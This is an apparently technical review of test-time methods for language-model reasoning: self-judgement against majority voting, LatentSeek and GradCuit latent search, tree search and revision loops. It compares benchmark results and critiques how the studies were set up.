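A judge can select a correct answer that a majority vote would miss. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 samples gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution scored 0.98, the most common answer 0.36, and the best-scoring wrong answer 0.76. A judge that gave a single accept-or-reject verdict would probably have accepted several of these answers and left the choice to chance. Averaging many verdicts gave finer-grained scores, which ranked the correct answer first.

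For the same reason, the limit in the first example doesn't apply directly to graded scores. For questions with at least one correct sample, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they added samples, even though the judge had more wrong answers to reject. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. Other judges become less accurate when N is large.

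The procedure needed more than verdicts on individual answers to work this well. Without the paired comparisons, it solved 457 of the MATH questions, three fewer than the vote. On hard MATH questions, with a cut-off that made the two error rates roughly equal, the judge accepted 86% of correct answers and 17% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 5 even with 20 verdicts per answer. The full procedure cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time.

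### Recent results with few samples

More recent experiments mostly use between 4 and 32 samples. In mathematics, small models still tend to choose among their own answers less accurately than a simple vote would. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, drew four samples per problem from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Where the samples disagreed, either the model that wrote them or the larger gpt-oss-120b checked each distinct answer. The judge had to quote the facts from the problem that the solution relied on, say whether the solution used them correctly, and give a verdict. If several answers passed, the method chose the one with the most votes, and if none passed, it kept the majority answer. gpt-oss-120b also judged the answers in free form, without having to quote the problem.

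| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 85.1% | 51.6% | 20.5% |
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Check by the same model | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| Check by gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| Free-form judgement by gpt-oss-120b | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Coverage | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The self-check recovered 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MATH-500 and 6% on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Voting recovered 36%, 28% and 16%. Free-form judgement by the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, recovered 96%, 84% and 76% from the same samples. Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped to approve, which could favour it as a judge. But on only the original problems, its free-form judgement still beat voting by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points.

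The self-check lost to voting because it wasn't reliable enough to outweigh the evidence from the votes. In a part of GSM8K that Agrawal and colleagues set aside for tuning, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote 9.7% of the time. The odds that the first is correct are 32.4 times those of the second, so a judge that accepts the lone answer should overrule the majority only if its likelihood ratio is above 32.4. The ratio for self-checks was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, while for gpt-oss-120b it was 47.5 on GSM8K and 11.8 on MATH-500. A self-check was therefore too weak to justify overruling any majority and was useful only for breaking exact ties. On GSM8K, it replaced 18 wrong majority answers with correct ones and 57 correct majority answers with wrong ones.

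*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) examines whether this improves with size, using models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The judge disagreed with the vote on 30 of the 150 GSM8K questions at the smallest size, 17 at the middle size and 8 at the largest. When exactly one of the two was right, the judge was right in only 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of cases, respectively. The larger models mainly agreed with the vote more often. With so few disagreements at 7 billion parameters, this is weak evidence about larger models.

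In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), selecting answers by the probability the model had given its own text was about as accurate as voting. The test used Countdown, a number puzzle, with 32 samples per question, including at least one right and one wrong. Selecting by probability was correct for 75.7% of the questions, compared with 75.3% for voting. A separate model trained for the task reached 96.9%.

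Self-judgement is more useful for programs, where voting is hard to apply. GPT-5.4 nano achieved its 78% recovery in software repair by comparing its own changes. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses comparisons. The model reads two of its solutions together and rates each from 1 to 10, and a clear win counts for more than a narrow one. Later rounds pair solutions with similar results, as in a Swiss chess tournament, so most comparisons are between closely matched solutions.

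With 16 samples from GPT-OSS-20B, comparing solutions with each other solved 73.3% of the problems in CodeContests, a set of programming-competition tasks, while rating each solution separately solved 66.1%. On SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight code changes per task and judged them without running the code. The first change was correct for 26.3% of tasks, the one with the best separate rating for 28.3%, and the winner of the comparisons for 33.3%.

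Ties seem to explain part of the difference. On one programming problem, the model rated 12 of its 16 solutions 10 out of 10, and the one it selected was too slow for large inputs. Comparing solutions side by side exposed the difference in method, and the model chose a faster, correct one. These results favour comparisons more than Landesberg's results do, which came from comparing every pair among four chat answers. The choice of pairs may matter. Singh and colleagues' tournament solved 76.3% of problems in one benchmark, compared with 72.5% for random pairs. A program also has a definite standard of correctness, while two chat answers may both be acceptable.

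### Choosing an answer or solving the problem again

A judge that picks the right answer may have worked it out for itself, in which case the candidates were unnecessary. Agrawal and colleagues can't rule this out for gpt-oss-120b, because they didn't test how many of the original problems it solves alone. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this by running the same judge with and without the candidates:

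Selection Increment = accuracy when choosing among candidates − accuracy with the candidates withheld

Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right and a judge choosing among the same candidates gets 80. If the judge gets 82 when it answers without the candidates, the increment is −2, and asking it directly would have been better. If it gets only 60 without them, the increment is +20, and the candidates helped a lot.

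As a second control, the paper uses a stricter scoring that gives credit only for a correct answer that was among the candidates. The usual scoring also counts it as a successful selection when the judge names a correct answer that no candidate gave.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions about long videos. Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers per question, and various judges looked at frames from the video again before choosing one. On the Video-Holmes benchmark, a single attempt was right 55.6% of the time and the vote was right 58.9% of the time. Coverage was 78.8%.

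| Judge | Accuracy alone | Accuracy choosing | Selection Increment | Points above the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, judging its own answers | 27.7% | 59.0% | +28.7 | +0.05 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |

(The differences cover only questions with a valid answer in both runs, so they don't always equal the difference between the columns.)

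Phi-3.5-Vision gained a lot from seeing the candidates but still did worse than counting votes. A high increment can just mean that the judge is poor at solving the questions itself. Qwen3.5-27B has the highest increment in the table, but it scored 27.7% without candidates, half its average when it wrote the samples, so much of its increment reflects that weak run. When it selected among its own answers, it recovered about 14%, the same as the vote. On TempCompass, another benchmark, it chose the most common answer for 95.1% of the questions, so it largely repeated the vote while using more compute.

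Even the strongest judge recovered only 28% on Video-Holmes, and under strict scoring its lead over the vote was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. On TempCompass, Muse Spark 1.1 raised accuracy from 79.2% to 87.2%, but it scored about one point higher when answering without the candidates, so the gain came from using a better model rather than from selecting well.

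When a model judges its own answers, withholding the candidates from the judge only produces another attempt by the same model. Comparing self-judgement with a vote over many attempts is a better test of whether judging adds anything to solving the problem again. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 135 LiveBench Math questions and 97 reasoning questions by judging 200 of its own samples, compared with 120 and 73 by voting over 1,000.

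## Iterative search on one problem with each reward

Iterative search uses the reward for one attempt to shape the next, unlike best-of-N, which leaves its candidates unchanged. LatentSeek is a useful example because Li and colleagues ran it with both self-reward and exact match on the same models and problems.

### How LatentSeek works

For each token it writes, a language model first computes a long list of numbers called a hidden vector. Its output layer then turns this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. LatentSeek changes some of the hidden vectors and leaves the model's own parameters alone:

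1. The model writes an ordinary step-by-step answer, always taking the most probable token.
2. The model judges the answer with the four-part checklist. If the reward is above a threshold, the search returns the answer and ends.
3. Otherwise, the program keeps the hidden vectors for the first part of the answer, usually the first 10% or 20% of its tokens.
4. It uses the reward to update those vectors.
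5. It converts each updated vector into its most probable token, which gives the answer a new opening.
6. The model continues from that opening and completes the answer in the ordinary way.
7. The model judges the new answer. Steps 4 to 7 repeat until the reward passes the threshold or the program has made ten updates.

The search returns the latest answer, even if an earlier one had a higher reward.

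The update in step 4 is a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that makes choices more probable after a high reward and less probable after a low one. For a single decoded answer, the formula is:

z_t ← z_t + η × R × ∇ log π(x_t | z_t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z_t | The hidden vector at position t |
| x_t | The token that the program decoded at that position |
| π(x_t \| z_t) | The probability of that token, given the vector |
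| ∇ log π | The change to the vector that would raise the logarithm of this probability fastest |
| R | The reward for the complete answer |
| η | The learning rate, which sets the size of the step (0.03 in most runs) |

The rewards in LatentSeek lie between −1 and 0, so an update can never make the tokens in the answer's current opening more probable. Suppose an answer begins with "First", which has a probability of 60%, and the next most probable token is "Let", with 35%. A negative reward lowers the probability of "First", and after one or more updates "Let" becomes more probable. The reward is the same at every position, so an error in the last calculation penalizes every token in the opening equally.

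The program also changes each position independently, which often garbles the text. In one example, the model's first answer to a problem about two trains was 197.5 miles. After the search, the answer opened with "Let find this, let'll more understand it" and ended with the correct distance, 230 miles. Li and colleagues take such cases as a sign that a model's best reasoning paths differ from human ones. A simpler explanation is that changing the opening leads the model to solve the problem again slightly differently, and some of the new attempts are right.

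Changing the opening of an answer works better than changing a later part. On GSM8K with one answer format, the five models averaged 73.4% without search and 83.3% with LatentSeek, which changes the opening. They averaged 78.2% when the edits started 40% of the way through the answer, where much of the approach is already set.

### Results with self-reward and exact match

The five models came from the Qwen and Llama families and had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered in two formats, with the final answer either in a LaTeX box or in a JSON field. With exact match, the reward was 0 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, which Li and colleagues call a perfect sparse reward. The table averages the results over all five models and both formats.

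| Benchmark | Problems | No search | Self-reward | Exact match | Recovery by self-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 67.5% | 80.2% | 90.2% | 56% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 53.3% | 57.8% | 75.5% | 20% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 2.3% | 8.7% | 13.0% | 59% |

Self-reward recovered more than half of the exact-match gain on GSM8K's school-level problems, but only a fifth on MATH-500's harder ones. These fractions are approximate because exact match stands in for a perfect selector, and the two searches don't always produce the same candidate answers.

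The AIME figure is much less reliable than the other two because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. The average gain was about two problems with self-reward and three with exact match, and ordinary runs can differ by as much. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 12.3%, plus or minus 3.2 points, for repeated runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 30 problems. Li and colleagues started from 6.7% for this model with boxed answers and reached 13.3% with self-reward, which is about what other researchers measured without a search. A newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, rose from 63.3% to 73.3% with boxed answers, a gain of three problems.

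Gains also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K with boxed answers, self-reward raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 28 points and Qwen2-7B-Instruct by 16, together more than 90% of the total gain across the five models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the strongest of the five, rose from 92.0% to only 92.5% with self-reward, compared with 95.9% with exact match.

### Longer searches

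Li and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose quickly with self-reward over the first updates, then plateaued. With exact match, accuracy kept improving and stayed higher for every model. They attribute the plateau to the judge's errors, and add that self-reward accuracy eventually rose above the plateau as the search continued.

One would expect a plateau from a judge that accepts some wrong answers. Take 100 problems on which the model's first answer is wrong. Suppose each new attempt has a 20% chance of being right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The judge accepts 30 of the wrong first answers, and the search never returns to those problems. In each later round, it accepts more wrong answers, which ends the search on those problems too.

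| Rounds of search | Problems corrected with the judge | Problems corrected with exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 20 |
| 3 | 24 | 49 |
| 10 | 30 | 89 |

After ten rounds, the judge has accepted an answer to nearly every problem, so a longer search has almost nothing left to work on. Exact match removes a problem only once the answer is right. (The example assumes independent attempts, which is generous to both rewards, since LatentSeek's successive answers are closely related.)

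Li and colleagues then ran the exact-match version for up to 256 updates with their smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 54.8% without search, 75.8% with up to ten updates, and 82.8% with up to 256. On AIME 2024, its correct answers rose from one to seven (23.3%). They note that the MATH-500 result is only 2.7 points below o1-preview's, a much larger OpenAI reasoning model.

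The comparison with o1-preview is misleading because that model had to commit to an answer without the answer key, while the exact-match score measures coverage, meaning whether any attempt was correct. Coverage can require little skill on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that checked 257 different random numbers per problem against the answer key would be expected to solve 25.7% of the problems. LatentSeek solved 23.3% with up to 257 attempts per problem. The model was not necessarily guessing, since many of its attempts probably repeated the same answer, but the score alone can't show that it did better than random guessing.

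The fair comparison is with pass@256, the coverage of 256 ordinary samples from the same model. Li and colleagues instead compare their result with the 81.8% on MATH-500 reported in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), which also used 256 answers from this model. In that paper, a separately trained model that scores individual reasoning steps guided the choice of a final answer, without the answer key. The method could therefore work on new problems, and the coverage of its 256 answers must be at least 81.8%.

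Ordinary sampling may well match LatentSeek's coverage. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved about 27% of MATH problems on a single attempt, and 100 ordinary samples raised coverage to 82.9%. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has twice that single-attempt accuracy. The two experiments used different selections of MATH problems, but 256 samples from the Qwen model would probably cover close to 82.8% or more.

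Li and colleagues also argue that their search is more efficient, because it took 61.8 updates per problem on average, compared with 256 samples for ordinary sampling. Most of that saving comes from the answer key. The 17.2% of problems that the search never solved used all 256 updates, so the solved ones took about 21 on average. Ordinary sampling would also finish early on most problems if it stopped at the first answer that matched the key.

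### Steering, stopping and selecting

A reward can steer an iterative search by affecting the next attempt, stop it once an answer scores well enough, and select which of several finished answers to return. Best-of-N uses a reward only to select. LTPO uses Ye and colleagues' confidence reward to steer the search and to select the numbers from which the model writes its answer. LatentSeek uses its reward to steer and to stop, and it returns the answer it stops on.

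With exact match as the reward, LatentSeek's updates only push the search away from the last attempt. Every wrong answer gets a reward of −1, whether it is one digit off or nonsense, so the updates are the same as they would be with a constant reward of −1. The answer key affects the search only by determining when it stops.

The grades in the self-reward can affect the search only after the first update. An answer that passes three of the four checks produces a smaller gradient than one that fails them all, but Li and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. On the first update this cancels the size of the reward, so scores of −0.33 and −1 move the vectors by practically the same amount in the same direction. On later updates, the grade can have an effect through its size relative to earlier ones.

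Li and colleagues tested whether the reward's content matters by replacing it with a constant. On GSM8K with JSON answers, the average over five models was 61.6% without search, 63.0% with the constant reward and 77.2% with self-reward. The self-reward therefore contains useful information. A constant reward neither steers the search towards better answers nor signals when to stop, so the test can't separate these two uses of the information. Exact match reached 89.0% in the same setting, although its updates were no better informed than a constant's, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from stopping at the right moment.

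The quality of the reward also mattered. When a separately trained reward model replaced self-judgement, the search averaged 64.8%, little more than with the constant reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's noisy scores.

*GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the reward's role in steering the search from its role in stopping it. The method adds the phrase "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step" to the prompt and changes the model's internal vectors for that phrase, halfway through its layers. Every later token can draw on these vectors, so each update takes the whole answer into account instead of only its opening, and the search can change the reasoning without having to garble the text. The same model acts as the judge. It is given the question and the final answer, and returns 0 to accept the answer or −1 to reject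 it. The search stops at the first acceptance or after ten updates.

The search ends when the judge accepts an answer, so every GradCuit update has a reward of −1, as with exact match. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish better rejected answers from worse ones. Yu and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions on five models and three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

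| Version | Further attempts after a rejection | Change between attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | – | 60.5% |
| Added phrase | No | – | 62.0% |
| Added phrase, random changes | Yes | Random direction | 64.2% |
| Full GradCuit | Yes | Away from the rejected answer | 66.6% |

Yu and colleagues describe the version with random changes as a random walk without reward guidance, but according to their appendix, it still uses self-reward to decide when to stop. Its gain of about two points over the added phrase therefore comes from trying more random changes whenever the model rejects its own answer. The random version also matched LatentSeek, which averaged 64.1% on the same 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

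The remaining 2.4 points look like the contribution of steering, and Yu and colleagues call this the decisive gain. However, the guided and random steps differ in length as well as direction. With Adam, the first update moves each number in the vectors by about 0.001. A random step has a total length of 0.001, spread over tens of thousands of numbers, so it is a few hundred times shorter. Random steps of the same length as the guided ones might have done better or worse. Yu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

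A fairer test of steering would compare it with selection using the same reward and the same number of answers. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this in *Token-Disentangled Latent Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Reasoning*, using models that answer questions about images. Their reward compares how probable an answer is with and without the image, and needs no answer key. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single attempt averaged 67.4% on three reasoning benchmarks. Using the reward only to choose among 16 answers raised this to 68.0%. The full method, which also used rewards to change the model's hidden vectors over four rounds, reached 69.9%. With InternVL3.5-8B, the corresponding figures were 70.0%, 71.6% and 72.1%. Steering therefore added about two points in the first model and half a point in the second. Some of that gain may come from a second reward, for attention to the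 image, which only the full method used.

Longer searches soon stopped helping with this method too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on the reasoning benchmarks rose from 68.3% with one round to 69.9% with four, and was 69.8% with 16. The search had a fixed number of rounds, so accepting an answer too early can't explain the plateau.

*∇-Reasoner* refines the text using gradients from a reward model, along with the language model's own probabilities. The reward can therefore guide changes to individual parts of an answer, whereas LatentSeek applies one number to the entire opening.

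### What the judge's accuracy leaves out

If self-reward serves mainly to stop the search, its false-positive rate matters more than its overall accuracy. The checklist's 82.7% agreement with the answer key on GSM8K is weak evidence about that rate, because about 80% of the answers were correct.

Two very different judges can have the same accuracy. Suppose the search produces 100 answers, of which 80 are correct:

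| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agreement with the answer key | 83% | 83% |
| False-positive rate | 85% | 0% |

The lenient judge would end the search on most wrong answers, leaving almost no room for improvement. The strict judge would never end it on a wrong answer, but would send 17 correct answers back for revision. In LatentSeek, revising these answers uses extra computation and, because the method discards the earlier answer, can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

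The number of updates roughly indicates how lenient one of the judges was. On GSM8K with boxed answers, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 0.05 updates per problem, or about 66 over the whole benchmark. Its first answer was wrong on 105 problems. Even if each update had been on a different one of these problems, the judge would have accepted about 39 wrong answers without any search. Allowing for rounding in the average, its false-positive rate on first answers was at least 30%. The rate was probably higher, since some problems must have taken several updates and some of the rejected answers may have been correct. This was the model whose judgements agreed with the answer key most often.

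### A rerun with higher baselines

The size of LatentSeek's gains depends heavily on the models' accuracy without it. In August 2026, Yu and colleagues reran LatentSeek to compare it with GradCuit. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with boxed answers, the original paper reports a rise from 50.2% to 78.5%. In the rerun, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.6%. The gain shrank from 28.3 points to 0.9 because the starting accuracy was 31.5 points higher in the rerun, while the final accuracy was only 4.1 points higher.

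Both papers tested three of the same models. The table gives the change in percentage points from no search to LatentSeek with self-reward:

| Model and answer format | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, rerun | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, boxed | +28.4 | +0.9 | +7.0 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JSON | +14.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, boxed | +1.0 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +3.4 |
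| Qwen2.5-7B, JSON | +18.7 | −0.8 | +3.8 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, boxed | +0.5 | −0.3 | +2.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, JSON | +0.9 | +0.5 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| Average | +10.7 | +0.6 | +4.3 | +2.9 |

In the rerun, the gain on GSM8K almost disappeared, while about two-thirds of the gain on MATH-500 remained. Yu and colleagues had replaced the four-part checklist with GradCuit's single verdict on the final answer, and allowed these models 2,048 tokens per answer instead of 1,024. The rerun was not independent, because LatentSeek's first author also led the GradCuit project. But the baseline runs used no judge or search, so neither can explain the difference in the baselines.

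Answer formatting is a likely cause. A grading program has to find the final answer before comparing it with the key, and programs differ in how strictly they do this. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), which also tests Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, takes the final boxed answer if there is one and otherwise the last line of text, so a correct number alone on the last line counts even without a box. A program that requires the box would mark the same answer wrong, and a search can then get credit for solving the problem just by getting the model to add the box.

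Several details of the original experiment fit this explanation. On the same problems, the Llama model scored 50.2% with boxed answers and 69.1% with JSON, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 68.1% with boxed answers and 15.3% with JSON. A change of format shouldn't affect a model's arithmetic that much. Li and colleagues also added a format reward for Llama's boxed answers and gave it three times the weight of the final-answer check. They list a score of 83.4% for the Llama model when its prompt included a few worked examples, which show how to set out an answer. LatentSeek's best score with that model was 83.7%.

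None of this proves that formatting caused the low baselines. The shorter token limit may have cut off some answers, although GSM8K solutions are usually brief, and the two teams may have set up the prompts differently in ways their papers don't describe. Large gains also didn't require a format reward. In the JSON runs, which had none, self-reward still raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.3% to 44.2%. Answers after that search were on average 3.8 times as long as the original answers, so the originals may have left out most of the reasoning.

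Formatting also affects comparisons between search methods. On GSM8K with JSON answers, Li and colleagues report 77.2% for LatentSeek and 66.7% for best-of-10 with the same self-reward. Much of that difference comes from the smallest model, which scored 7.7% with best-of-10, lower than its score without search. Leaving it out reduces LatentSeek's advantage from 10.5 points to 3.9.

If the GSM8K gains came largely from fixing the answer format, the 56% recovery on that benchmark is weak evidence of how well self-reward identifies correct reasoning. Exact match would benefit from the same fixes, because an answer the program can't read doesn't match the key. The 20% recovery on MATH-500 is probably a better measure, since the gains there held up better.

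Simple voting scored slightly higher than LatentSeek in the rerun. Over all 30 combinations of model, benchmark and format, one attempt averaged 57.9%, LatentSeek 60.8%, a vote among five samples 62.1% and GradCuit 64.5%. The vote had an advantage with JSON because it discarded answers the program couldn't parse. On MATH-500 with JSON answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.4% on a single attempt, 45.2% with LatentSeek and 68.4% with the vote. With boxed answers on that benchmark, it scored 76.4% with LatentSeek and 73.8% with the vote.

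Ma and colleagues provide a more independent test, but they used image questions and a rule-based reward instead of a prompted verdict. LatentSeek with a reward for reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on the three reasoning benchmarks from 67.4% to 66.3%, while best-of-16 raised it to 68.3%. InternVL3.5-8B gained 0.3 points with LatentSeek and 1.3 with best-of-16. LatentSeek lowered both models' averages on three benchmarks that mainly test perception.

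## Tree search, revision loops and test-time training

An exact-match reward can't assess an unfinished solution, because there is no final answer to compare with the key. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) formalize this in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* as an outcome reward that is zero at every token before the last. A model can score each step right after writing it, so a search can abandon a bad start early. This ability is the best argument for self-reward, and tree search uses it the most.

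### Tree search with self-scored steps

Tree search builds a solution step by step. At each step the model proposes several continuations, a judge scores them, and the program extends only the most promising ones. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used GPT-4 both to propose and to judge. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search works like this:

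1. GPT-4 proposes first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. GPT-4 makes a few trial calculations with the remaining numbers and rates the chance of reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this three times for each proposal.
3. The program keeps the five partial solutions with the best ratings and drops the rest. Keeping a fixed number at each step makes this a form of beam search.
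4. The process repeats until one number remains. The first proposal can continue with 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24, while the second is a dead end.

Yao and colleagues tested this on 100 fairly hard games:

| Method | Source of the reward | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step attempt | None | 4% |
| Vote among 100 attempts | Agreement | 9% |
| Direct answer, revised up to ten times | A program that checks the equation | 27% |
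| Best of 100 step-by-step attempts | A perfect selector | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one partial solution | Self-reward | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five | Self-reward | 74% |

The wider tree search solved more games than a perfect selector could have by choosing from 100 finished attempts. About 60% of the step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first step, so best-of-N used most of its computation to finish games it could no longer win. Judging steps let the search use that computation on better first steps.

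The Game of 24 suits this method unusually well. A solution has only three steps, and after the first one there are three numbers left to evaluate. An ordinary program could try all of the few thousand possible sequences almost instantly. Judging whether a half-finished proof will work is much harder.

Longer solutions also give the judge more chances to discard the right path. Suppose the search keeps one partial solution at a time and can't go back. If the judge keeps the right branch 90% of the time at each step, the search is still on the right path after ten steps with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%.

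| Right branch kept at each step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

If the failures were spread evenly over the three steps, the success rates in the Game of 24 would correspond to about 77% per step when keeping one partial solution and 90% when keeping five. (Some failures probably came from poor proposals rather than poor judgement.) At those rates, the success rate on a ten-step problem would be 7% with one partial solution and 37% with five. Keeping more branches and backtracking both help, but they require more calls to the model. The calculation also assumes that only one route leads to the answer, whereas in mathematics there are often several.

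### How accurate the judge has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how good a judge must be before tree search is worthwhile. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta, wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K problems. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using the judge's scores:

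- **Reranking** samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score, so it is best-of-N with N = 5.
- **Revision** rewrites the best program for up to ten rounds. It stops when the score passes 0.99 or fails to improve three times in a row.
- **Tree search** adds one line of Python or one clause of a query at a time. To score a step, it has the model complete the program several times and takes the best score among the completions.

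A first experiment simulated a judge of known accuracy by taking scores based on the correct answer and inverting a fixed share of them at random. Tree search did worse than both reranking and revision when the judge was at most 80% accurate, and began to beat them at 90%. Revision was usually no better than reranking until the judge was perfect. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other two methods.

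CodeLlama-13B's accuracy was far below 90% when it judged its own programs. Given one correct and one wrong program, it scored the correct one higher in 58.2% of pairs on Spider, 49.4% on Bird (about chance) and 62.2% on GSM8K.

| Benchmark and reward | Reranking | Revision | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, self-reward (62.3% without search) | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| Spider, perfect judge | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
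| Bird, self-reward (16.0% without search) | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Bird, perfect judge | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K, self-reward (39.4% without search) | 39.7% | 10.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, perfect judge | 64.1% | 66.0% | 73.0% |

(The GSM8K figures for tree search cover 100 of the 500 problems, because the method was so slow.)

With self-reward, all three methods did worse on the database tasks than a single answer without search. Revision collapsed on GSM8K because CodeLlama-13B, when asked for a corrected program, copied the old one and added an explanation in English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the judge's score, but the resulting program no longer ran.

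In half of a sample of 50 misjudged pairs from Bird, the judge had preferred a query that the database couldn't execute. Running each program and showing the judge the result raised its accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 79.6%, and accuracy with reranking from 13.3% to 21.0%. The reward then no longer depends only on the model's own judgement, because the execution result comes from outside the model. Even with execution results, neither revision nor tree search was significantly better than reranking with the same judge.

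Revision can also discard a correct answer it has already found. With the best judge on Spider, revision failed 37 tasks that reranking solved. In 15 of them, the loop had written a correct query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

CodeLlama-13B is now a very weak model, and GPT-4-Turbo was already a much better judge at the time, picking the correct program in 93.8% of GSM8K pairs, though in only about 76% of pairs on the database tasks. The 90% threshold may be less useful as a general rule than it looks, because the simulated judge made its errors at random. A real judge may misjudge the same step in every branch that contains it, and exploring more branches doesn't correct that.

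The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tree search is most effective when a task has a reliable check of the final result or a highly accurate judge. It gives mathematics and programming as the usual examples, with reported gains of 10% to 40% over a single answer.

### Revision with and without the answer key

A revision loop judges complete answers, so exact match can replace the model's verdict without any other change. Huang and colleagues compared the two by using either the answer key or the model's own judgement to decide when to stop. In each round, the model reviewed its previous answer, wrote feedback, and answered the question again given that feedback.

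The gap on everyday reasoning was extreme for GPT-3.5, but the direction was the same in the other tests:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Answer key decides | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

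HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. The test used only 100 of them, so a one-point difference is a single question.

The answer key protects every correct first answer from revision. Without it, a loop gains only if it repairs more answers than it breaks. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and b the share of correct answers that it breaks:

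accuracy after revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

Revision raises accuracy above its starting value a only when the ratio of the repair rate to the breakage rate, r/b, is greater than a/(1 − a). For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, which started at 75.9%, the repair rate has to be more than 3.1 times the breakage rate. For GPT-4, which started at 95.5%, it has to be more than 21 times. A strong model therefore has to change its answers very rarely, since almost all of them are right. GPT-3.5 kept its GSM8K answer about three-quarters of the time, but its changes broke correct answers more often than they repaired wrong ones.

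Changing the wording of the review prompt didn't solve the problem. With three different prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, 90.0% and 91.0% after two rounds. These losses are one to three questions out of 200 and could be chance. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, which is too large a loss to be chance.

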